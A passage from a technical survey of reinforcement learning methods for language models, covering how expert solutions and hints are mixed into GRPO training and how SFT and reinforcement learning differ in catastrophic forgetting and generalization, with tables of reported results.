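Most of the methods below build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The advantage of answer $i$ is

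$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Every token in the answer gets this advantage, which raises or lowers the token's probability as in on-policy distillation.

If all the answers fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all of them succeed. One correct expert solution in a group of eight changes this:

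| Group | Expert's solution | Each correct attempt | Each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight failed attempts | – | – | 0 |
| Expert's solution and seven failures | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| Expert's solution, five successes and two failures | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

In the last row, the expert's solution counts no more than each of the model's own successes. The formula therefore reduces the expert's influence on each problem as the model learns to solve it, without a schedule.

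Small models often produce groups of attempts with no successes. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model failed all eight attempts on nearly half of the 256 problems in a batch. Larger groups help, but only a little when successes are very rare. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of failing all eight attempts, but only a 4 percent chance of failing all 64. If its success rate is 0.1 percent, it still has a 94 percent chance of failing all 64.

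### Can reward training exceed what the model can already sample?

Researchers study this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning does not give a model reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model. They found that it makes correct answers more frequent but narrows the range of problems the model can solve in 256 attempts, according to *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025).

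Later experiments support the first half of this. Nath and colleagues trained five models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the problems the models learned to solve were ones they had already solved at least once in 16 attempts before training. Every model also learned to solve some problems it had missed all 16 times, but some of these may not reflect new abilities, because a model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem misses it 16 times in a row 44 percent of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. When given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once.

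In the same paper, however, training for 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy under lenient grading from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model during training. The model's pass@1024 rose early and then leveled off, while its single-attempt accuracy kept rising. Training first widened the range of problems the model could solve, then made it more reliable within that range.

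*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows how an overall score can hide gains on problems the model previously couldn't solve. After reinforcement learning, the model solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it no longer solved a larger number of others. Training only on problems with no success in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the original model's, while training on problems with higher success rates could lower it.

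The 2026 evidence therefore contradicts a strict ceiling, though most of the gain still comes from making solutions the model could already find more likely. No pass@k test can show that a solution is impossible for a model. If the model finds it once in 10,000 attempts on average, 256 attempts will miss it 97 percent of the time. In practice, the limit is the number of attempts the trainer can run. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directs a teacher's help to a few problems near this limit, which improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning.

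### A full expert solution in the group

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) put one solution by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in each group with seven of the student's own attempts. Their method, LUFFY, doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the expert solution's advantage is +0.875 when all seven attempts fail and +0.25 when five succeed.

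The expert's solution is off-policy, and the standard correction multiplies each token's update by the student's probability for that token divided by the expert's. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1, which saves computing it. If the student gives a token probability $\pi$, the push on that token's score is then proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is tiny for an unlikely token. The student learns the expert tokens it already half expected and ignores the unfamiliar ones, and its answers quickly lose variety. To counter this, Yan and colleagues replace $\pi$ in the objective with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$, which they call policy shaping. The table gives the size of the push before multiplying by the advantage:

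| Student's probability for the expert's token | Standard correction | Policy shaping | Direct imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

With shaping, a token that the student gives a 1 percent probability affects training slightly more than one it gives 50 percent. But shaping can increase a token's effect on training at most tenfold, so a token that the student almost never writes still has very little effect.

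LUFFY averaged 50.1 percent on six benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Reinforcement learning alone reached 45.5 percent, and supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 48.2 percent but used about 70 percent more GPU time than LUFFY. On a hard set of problems, another model's reward fell to zero under reinforcement learning alone but rose steadily with LUFFY.

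### Part of a solution, or a separate imitation step

BREAD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives the model only as much of the expert's solution as it needs:

1. The model makes eight attempts. If any succeeds, training proceeds as usual.
2. If all fail, the program divides the expert's solution into ten parts, shows the model the first half, and lets it make eight attempts at the rest.
3. If all of these fail, the program shows more of the solution. If all succeed, it shows less.
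4. When a group contains both successes and failures, the model trains on its own continuations.

As in Jump-Start RL, when the expert supplies the first steps, the learner has fewer left to get right. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each right 30 percent of the time, a group of eight rollouts has about a 2 percent chance of containing a correct solution. If the expert supplies the first three steps, the chance rises to 53 percent.

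A 3-billion-parameter model trained with BREAD scored 64.7 percent on NuminaMath-CoT, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 47.5 percent for GRPO alone and 53.7 percent for SFT followed by GRPO. BREAD needed expert solutions for only 37 percent of the training samples. On the easier MATH benchmark, it did no better than SFT followed by GRPO (84.3 compared with 84.6 percent). Zhang and colleagues also trained on 400 problems that the model had failed three times even after SFT, and only BREAD clearly improved the model's results on similar test problems.

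*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts by showing the model the whole expert solution and shows less of it as training goes on. If the model's continuation fails, the method uses the full expert solution instead. Without this fallback, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 46.2 and training later collapsed.

ReLIFT keeps imitation separate. It collects problems on which the model does badly during reinforcement learning, and runs SFT on expert solutions to those problems between the reward updates. Zhong and colleagues compared it with other methods, using the same training data and 7-billion-parameter model:

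| Method | Use of expert solutions | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning plus an SFT loss | Imitation throughout training | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Imitation first | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| Prefix-RFT | Openings of random length | 44.3% | 55.9% |
| LUFFY | One full solution in each group | 48.4% | 57.3% |
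| ReLIFT | SFT on hard problems only | 48.6% | 57.3% |
| MOER | Openings that get shorter during training | 49.1% | 59.0% |

The top four mathematics scores are within a point of each other, too close to rank the methods. LUFFY's lead over SFT followed by reinforcement learning was 1.9 points in Yan and colleagues' experiment but only 0.2 here. The methods differ more on general reasoning, where both methods that imitate every expert solution lose more than 11 points.

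LUFFY's results also vary by model. A general 7-billion-parameter model trained with LUFFY scored 2.7 percent on a multiple-choice science test. That is far below random guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports that LUFFY averaged 18.6 percent in mathematics on a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 19.7 for plain GRPO and 20.6 for BREAD.

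### The expert's reasoning in the model's own words

An expert solution can also fail to teach because of its wording. In *Reason in the Words You Speak*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about videos. Unlike LUFFY, their baseline treats the teacher's solution as if the student had written it and applies GRPO's usual clipping. In a good answer, clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction, often 20 percent, since the group was sampled. A token that starts at 60 percent can reach 72 percent before this happens, but one that starts at 0.1 percent can reach only 0.12 percent, so the student is still very unlikely to write it.

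Nouns from the question and other important words made up 71.8 percent of the clipped tokens. Removing clipping for these words raised the average score on three benchmarks from 35.9 to 52.0 percent. Removing it for the same number of random tokens raised the average to 48.4 percent, and removing it for all tokens, to 40.8 percent. The choice of tokens therefore mattered, but clipping can't be the whole explanation, because removing it for all tokens would then have helped most.

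Lee and colleagues' method, Echo-GRPO, has the student rewrite the teacher's solution before training. At each step, it multiplies two sets of token probabilities from the original student, one with the teacher's solution in view and one without. The rewritten text keeps the teacher's meaning but favors words the student would use anyway, so "school of fish" becomes "several fish".

| Model | GRPO | With the teacher's wording | With the student's wording |
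|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 50.9% | 48.5% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 55.9% | 39.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.2% | 53.6% | 58.2% |

Solutions in the teacher's wording lowered all three averages and left Qwen3-VL-4B worse than before any training (48.3 percent). Rewriting them reversed the drop, but improved on plain GRPO by at most 1.8 points.

### Helping only after total failure

Nath and colleagues tested how often to help. In their method, Guide, the model first attempts a problem alone. If every attempt fails, it tries again with a hint that describes the general approach without giving the solution. The update then trains the model to produce the resulting answers without the hint. They tried several rules for giving hints to a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks:

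| When the model gets a hint | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 49.3% | 67.1% |
| When all attempts fail | 51.0% | 70.2% |
| When fewer than 25 percent succeed | 50.5% | 69.9% |
| Always | 41.0% | 60.0% |

Giving hints only after every attempt failed worked best, though the 25 percent rule scored only half a point lower. Constant hints removed most of the gain over the untrained model, which scored 38.4 percent on one attempt. With longer answers, Guide beat GRPO by 0.3 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 3.4 points with the 32-billion-parameter model.

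Under the "always" rule, every attempt came with a hint, so the model never practiced alone. The experiment is therefore not evidence against methods like LUFFY, where the model makes most of the attempts in each group without help. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, including an expert solution in every group gave 48.6 percent, while using it only to replace one of the model's failed attempts gave 47.1 percent.

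Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, trained a model to operate a desktop computer from screenshots, adding expert-guided runs only when the model failed every attempt at a task. Their expert was Agent S2, a system that divides planning and clicking among several components, so its recordings looked little like the model's own behavior. Their method, BEPA, turns each recording into a short written plan for the model to carry out. BEPA stores the successful runs, which covered 88 of 115 tasks. When all eight attempts at a task fail during training, a stored run replaces one of them. Whenever the model succeeds unaided, its new run replaces the stored one.

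| Training method | All 369 tasks | 241 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.9% | 5.7% |
| GRPO | 23.6% | 5.3% |
| Converted expert recording after total failure | 23.9% | 1.3% |
| BEPA | 32.1% | 10.3% |

The held-out scores are low partly because neither the expert nor the untrained model could solve most of those tasks. The last two methods give help at the same moments, but only the one where the model carries out the plan itself produces a large gain. Choosing the right moment is therefore not enough if the expert's behavior is too different from the model's own.

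### Facts the model cannot sample

A model may eventually find a proof by trial and error, but it is unlikely to guess a birth date it has never seen. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 4-billion-parameter models on facts from documents the models had not seen. Its method, GRIN, begins with SFT on simple questions and answers. The model then writes more varied questions and reference answers with the document in view, and reinforcement learning trains it to answer them without the document.

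GRIN adds the reference answer to every group of eight model attempts, even when some of those attempts succeed. It replaces LUFFY's weighting with direct imitation, multiplied by the advantage. For a token with a probability of 0.01 percent, this push is about 1,000 times stronger than policy shaping, as the table of push sizes shows. But the reference answer's advantage shrinks as the model's own answers improve.

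When the last stage used GRPO alone, the model answered 1.8 percent of the test questions correctly. With more SFT it answered 14.1 percent, with LUFFY's update 20.4 percent, and with GRIN 35.1 percent. The strongest SFT method from earlier work was slightly better than GRIN at recalling single facts (54.5 versus 52.5 percent), but much worse on questions that required inference from several facts (7.1 versus 31.7 percent). The untrained model averaged 49.3 percent with the document in the prompt, so looking facts up is still better when the model can do it.

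### Three failures and their signs

The first failure is a loss of output diversity, which reinforcement learning can cause with or without an expert. In Yan and colleagues' run without expert solutions, the randomness of the model's choices fell almost to zero after about 200 steps. Adding expert solutions without policy shaping made it fall even faster, and that run lost its early lead over plain reinforcement learning. Typical signs are near-identical answers to the same problem and a pass@256 that falls while single-attempt accuracy rises. Removing problems the model already solves reliably may help, because *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found that these were the problems that reduced pass@256.

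Clipped updates on unlikely expert tokens are harder to notice, because the reward for the expert's solution looks normal. A trainer can log which expert tokens the clipping affects and check whether their probabilities rise over several rounds. If names and key terms stay unlikely while common words become more likely, the model is learning the expert's filler. Switching off clipping is not always safe. Zhong and colleagues found that LUFFY became unstable late in training because it did not clip updates on the model's own attempts, although Nath and colleagues had to remove clipping to keep training on hinted answers stable.

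A model that depends on hints earns a high reward in training but does poorly without them. Phan and colleagues gave one model the full solution every time. Its training reward rose quickly, but its answers shrank to a few tokens because it could copy the result without reasoning. In a simulation where every problem came with a hint that revealed the answer, accuracy fell to chance (1 percent) once the hints were removed.

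RGPO, the method of Phan and colleagues, avoids this by training on a hinted answer only if it gets a higher reward than every unaided answer, and by removing the hint from the prompt for that update. This also protects against errors in the reference solution. In the simulation, the reference was wrong on three of eight kinds of difficult decision. Imitating it gave 12.8 percent accuracy on hard problems, while RGPO reached 99.5 percent with an average of only seven or eight accepted answers per run. On the 3-billion-parameter model, RGPO averaged 26.8 percent in mathematics, versus 19.7 percent for GRPO.

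### Starting from the success rate on each problem

These results suggest a procedure that gives help problem by problem. The cutoffs are approximate and assume groups of eight.

1. Before training, have the model attempt each problem 64 times without help, and record its success rate. Repeat this occasionally, because the rates change.
2. If it succeeds more than about 90 percent of the time, drop the problem or use it rarely. At 90 percent, 43 percent of groups contain only successes and teach nothing.
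3. If it succeeds between about 10 and 90 percent of the time, train on its own attempts alone. At least 57 percent of groups will contain both successes and failures.
4. If it succeeds only a few times in 64, try larger groups first. At a success rate of 2 percent, eight attempts include a success 15 percent of the time, and 64 attempts 73 percent of the time.
5. If it never succeeds, show it a hint or the opening of an expert solution, and lengthen this until some attempts work. Train on the successful answers, and check that the improvement carries over to prompts without the hint.
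6. If it still fails with most of the solution in view, have it rewrite the solution in its own words and imitate that version. For a missing fact, imitate the reference answer directly. If it cannot follow even the full solution, set the problem aside until it has learned easier ones.

A model that fails all 64 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it, because a model with a 4 percent success rate would fail all 64 about 7 percent of the time. Unaided attempts should therefore continue alongside the aided ones. RGPO lengthens a problem's hint after a round in which every unaided attempt fails and shortens it otherwise. With eight unaided attempts per round, the hint tends to shrink once the model's unaided success rate passes about 8 percent.

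## What each kind of data does to abilities a model already has

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at things it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Since 2025, several groups have reported that reinforcement learning (RL) on a model's own rollouts preserves old skills better than SFT. An older claim is that RL also generalizes better to changed versions of a task. Many experiments support both claims, but much of the difference comes from the training data, which a trainer can change while still using SFT.

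### Distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can in a simulator. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

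A low learning rate reduces forgetting but also slows learning, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with SFT, then compared the best trade-offs from each. As models improved on the new task, their scores on earlier tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on earlier ones.

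The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

A quadratic function of this quantity explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models ($R^2=0.71$). A trainer can calculate the quantity without any data from the old tasks.

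### Relabeling digits by parity

To test this relationship with hundreds of complete training runs, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller task:

1. A three-layer network trains on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. Any digit of the right parity counts as a correct label, so an image of a 4 gets a random even label.
2. The network then trains on digits alone. Its loss of accuracy on clothing measures forgetting.
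3. Some SFT runs label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Others choose at random between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones.
4. The reinforcement learning runs reward any label of the right parity.
5. A final set of SFT runs uses "oracle" labels. For each image, these come from the distribution closest to the original network's among all distributions that are always correct.

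Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 18 percent and each odd digit 2 percent. If training leaves 0.1 percent on every label that it suppresses, the outcomes are:

| Labels for even digits | Trained network's answer to a 4 | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Each even digit, 19.9% | 0.21 |
| 0 or 4 | 49.6% each | 2.74 |
| Always 0 | 99.1% | 3.73 |

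All three networks in this example choose an even digit 99.5 percent of the time, but the last has moved much further from where it started. In the actual runs, about 500 per method, forgetting followed a single curve as a function of KL divergence, regardless of the method or labels ($R^2=0.96$). Measures of how far the network's weights had moved fit forgetting much less closely, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58.

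SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, even though it used no rollouts and no reward. Reinforcement learning's advantage must therefore come from the distribution it leads to, not from the algorithm itself. SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

Reinforcement learning tends toward a nearby distribution because it reweights answers the model already gives. If a model samples answers and discards the wrong ones, the rest follow its original distribution restricted to correct answers, which is the oracle's target. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the closest correct policy, under assumptions that neural networks generally don't meet. Calculating the oracle's target exactly is easy with ten labels but impractical for long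 text.

### How fresh the model's own answers must be

This suggests an alternative to reinforcement learning that takes less compute: sampling answers once from the original model, keeping the correct ones and running SFT on them. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found that this was not enough to prevent forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested them on the other tasks, mathematics and safety. After training on general knowledge, a 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on these tests with SFT on its own initial answers, 28.9 with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and 0.3 with GRPO.

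Chen and colleagues tested SFT with two Qwen models on two tasks, having the model write new answers at the start of each epoch, or pass through the training prompts. SFT on these fresh answers matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT and caused little or no forgetting.

Training on the initial answers failed even though they come from the distribution that the oracle argument recommends. The trained Llama still moved far from the original, with a KL divergence of 39.3 compared with 4.1 after GRPO. This is likely because it trained twice on at most five answers per prompt and fitted those answers instead of the distribution they came from. A sample represents the distribution much better when there are only ten possible labels, as in the digit task.

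Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of GRPO matter. REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare an answer with others in its group. Each cell shows the change on the new task, then the average change on old tasks, in percentage points:

| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2, −27.8 | +17.8, −7.7 | +18.4, −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | +25.5, −36.4 | +7.5, +0.8 | +60.4, +0.5 |
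| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2, −5.6 | +5.7, −2.9 | +17.0, −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | +10.4, −29.2 | +11.9, +0.1 | +29.2, +0.3 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but usually forgot a similarly small amount. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found no large drop without the penalty.

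*Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) attributes some of the protection against forgetting to clipping, because PPO without it badly damaged a robot model's other skills. But Chen and colleagues updated their models immediately after sampling, so clipping never took effect, yet the models forgot little. Clipping may matter more when several updates reuse the same rollouts.

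### Why mode-seeking can protect old skills

Reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, even though it behaves more like reverse KL than like SFT's forward KL and so might be expected to concentrate on a few modes, or peaks, of the distribution and forget the rest. Chen and colleagues explain this result with a simulation in which the policy is a curve with two humps. The larger hump represents old knowledge, and the smaller one has to move three units to match the new task.

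Forward KL trains on samples from the new task, where the policy has little probability. The policy's small hump first widens to cover those samples, then takes probability from the large hump, which covers the old task. By the time the policy had learned the new task, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reverse KL trains on the policy's own samples. Samples from the large hump already fit the old task, so that hump stays where it is while the small one moves to the new task.

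The result depends on the starting policy. A policy with only one hump has to leave the old task to learn the new one, and in that case reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL (0.70 compared with 0.64). With two humps, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was four to six units away.

The two objectives also had different targets. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) criticizes a similar comparison because forward KL fitted only new data, while the target for reverse KL included old behavior. The same is true here, so the direction of the KL divergence can't fully explain the result. This difference in targets also suggests that SFT would cause less forgetting if its data included examples of old tasks.

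### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Models may retain skills easily when the test tasks resemble their original training data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five recent image-reasoning tasks that were unfamiliar to it, one after another. GSPO is a variant of GRPO. CPO, the paper's own method, penalizes changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks.

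| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy after all five | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 59.5% |
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

GRPO and GSPO forgot less than SFT but still lost 11 and 14 points on the tasks they had learned. Luo and colleagues argue that what matters is drift on old prompts, and that KL on the new task is a good substitute only when the two kinds of prompt are similar. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and answers have at most $T$ tokens, the loss on an old task is at most

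$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on text the old model writes for that task. For 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the loss to 10 points, while 0.01 guarantees nothing.

Chen and colleagues also found that KL on the new task had a correlation of only 0.52 with forgetting across their models, methods and tasks, which weakens the case for using it as a universal measure. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen lost 14.0 points with a KL of 3.0 after SFT on general knowledge, but only 0.9 points with a KL of 34.9 after GRPO on arithmetic. KL on the new task is therefore most useful for comparing training runs on the same task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that SFT disrupted more of a model's internal circuits than reinforcement learning did, but learned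 the new task faster.

### The case that SFT memorizes

Keeping old abilities is different from applying a new one in changed conditions, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) warns that comparisons often mix the two. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) studied changed conditions. In its card game, an 11-billion-parameter model combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. The model trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then played with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". SFT and RL started from the same SFT checkpoint and used equal computation.

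| Changed condition | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New directions, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New directions, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards after training on black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

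SFT scored below the starting model in every row, while reinforcement learning improved on it. The reinforcement learner could also revise its answer after feedback from a verifier. In the text card game, ten rounds of checking raised accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for one round, so much of the gain there depended on feedback. Some SFT was necessary, because without it the model's rambling answers earned no reward. With too much SFT, the model kept applying the old rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

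### Varying the instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that SFT models fail under new rules because the instructions never change in training. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Sokoban models trained with "up", "down", "left" and "right" then had to use numbers for the same moves. In a fake version of this test, the prompt specified numbers but the program accepted only the old words. A model trained on answers alone scored 93 percent on the fake test and zero on the real one, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions.

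The remedy was to use random words as commands in each training example and explain them in the prompt. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Numbers as commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 40% |
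| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied commands fixed the failure to follow instructions, and written reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because the reasoning came from another model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. The demonstrations thus already contained the results of trial and error. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in places, with a Llama model solving only 43 percent of familiar puzzles.

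### Giving SFT as many rollouts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT usually trains on one answer per problem, while reinforcement learning trains on several. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse, though it worked better with answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning than with answers from a stronger 14-billion-parameter model.

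Reinforcement learning had used eight rollouts per problem. Giving SFT the same number of correct rollouts, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect rollouts closed it, perhaps because wrong solutions contain many correct steps. A mixture of the same total size, with 90 percent of answers from the reinforcement-trained model and 10 percent from the stronger model, generalized better than reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues found that larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, which the trained models then used on other tasks.

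Answer format may explain part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model scored 1.1 percent after SFT on the stronger model's answers. Guessing would score about 10 percent, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Most of the data in the winning mixture came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so this recipe still requires that training.

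### Moving demonstrations toward the model

The source of the demonstrations affects forgetting as well. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, therefore adapt demonstrations to the model that will learn from them. Their target is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers, as with the oracle labels for digits. The method builds each new solution in blocks of 32 tokens:

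1. With the expert's solution in its prompt, the model writes the next block.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it, again with the solution in view.
3. The program compares the old text $x$ with the new text $x'$, and accepts the new one with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{\kappa(x)}{\kappa(x')}\right\}$$

4. After ten rewrites, it fixes the text and moves on to the next block.

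Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the text without seeing the expert's solution, and $\kappa$ is the probability it assigns to the rewritten part when it can see the solution. The rule favors text the model would write unaided over text it writes only because it can see the solution.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each cell shows accuracy on the new task, then the average on five old benchmarks:

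| Training | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34%, 60% | 35%, 60% |
| SFT on expert solutions | 62%, 52% | 45%, 35% |
| SFT on a single rewrite by the model | 61%, 56% | 46%, 51% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 62%, 57% | 47%, 50% |
| SFT on resampled solutions | 66%, 59% | 46%, 52% |

In medicine, one simple rewrite gave nearly all the benefit, but every method lost at least 8 points on old tasks. Resampling helped more in mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 31.5 percent on hard problems before training, 24.3 after SFT on expert solutions, 45.7 after GRPO, and 49.5 after SFT on resampled solutions. It scored 54.5 percent when GRPO followed the SFT on resampled solutions.

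The data has to suit the particular model. Training Qwen on chemistry solutions resampled for another model, Olmo, worked worse than every other method tested. Resampling also takes a lot of compute. By Karan and colleagues' formula, resampling a solution of 1,856 tokens, their maximum, requires generating about 270,000 tokens, although this happens only once per dataset.

### Why the experiments disagree

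| Experiment | SFT data | Test of generalization | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Fixed instructions | New rules and images | Reinforcement learning |
| Lin and colleagues | Varied instructions, reasoning from a reinforcement-trained model | New commands, harder puzzles | SFT in most tests |
| Hou and colleagues | 138,000 rollouts, 90% from a reinforcement-trained model | Reasoning outside mathematics | SFT |
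| Karan and colleagues | Expert solutions resampled for the learner | Other mathematics benchmarks | SFT on average |

These results are compatible if generalization depends on what the data contains. When the instructions never change, a model can reach a low SFT loss while ignoring them. Training on one solution per problem leaves out rare methods, and training on unfamiliar wording forces the model to change in ways unrelated to the task. Reinforcement learning reduces the last two problems automatically because it samples many answers from the model itself. SFT's success with varied instructions and plain answers is the best evidence that it can generalize without data from reinforcement learning, but that experiment tested only changes in instructions. None of the four experiments shows that a small set of unmodified expert solutions generalizes as well as reinforcement learning.

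### What to measure before choosing

Before training, the trainer can check how likely the demonstrations are under the model by comparing their average log-probability per token with that of the model's own correct answers to the same prompts. If the averages are −1.5 and −0.3, the model gives the expert's tokens a typical probability of 22 percent and its own 74 percent. With a gap that large, it is worth trying to rewrite the demonstrations in the model's own words, and then trying resampling or reinforcement learning if that doesn't help. The trainer should also look at which tokens are unlikely, because the rewrite can replace unfamiliar phrasing but must keep new facts.

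A short trial of each method then shows how much the model forgets. The trainer needs held-out tests of the abilities that matter, including safety and answer format, and should compare checkpoints that do equally well on the new task. Otherwise a method can seem to preserve old skills only because the model has learned less of the new task. The tests need many questions, since even with 1,000 questions a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

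Between those tests, measuring KL on the new task is a check that takes less compute. The original model answers a few hundred new-task prompts once, and each checkpoint computes the log-probability of those same answers. Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability from the original model's and averaging over the answers gives an estimate of the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used. If it rises while accuracy on the new task stays level, the extra training is probably doing more harm than good. Repeating the calculation with prompts from old tasks gives the quantity in the bound by Luo and colleagues, and can reveal drift that the new task's prompts miss.

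## Learning with few demonstrations or none

A learner without an expert has to find actions better than its current ones and recognize that they are better. Programs for the board game Go have done both without seeing any human games. In the video game StarCraft and the board game Diplomacy, leaving out human data led to weak play, for different reasons. Some language models learn to reason without demonstrations, but only after pretraining on a vast amount of human text.

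### Building an expert out of the learner

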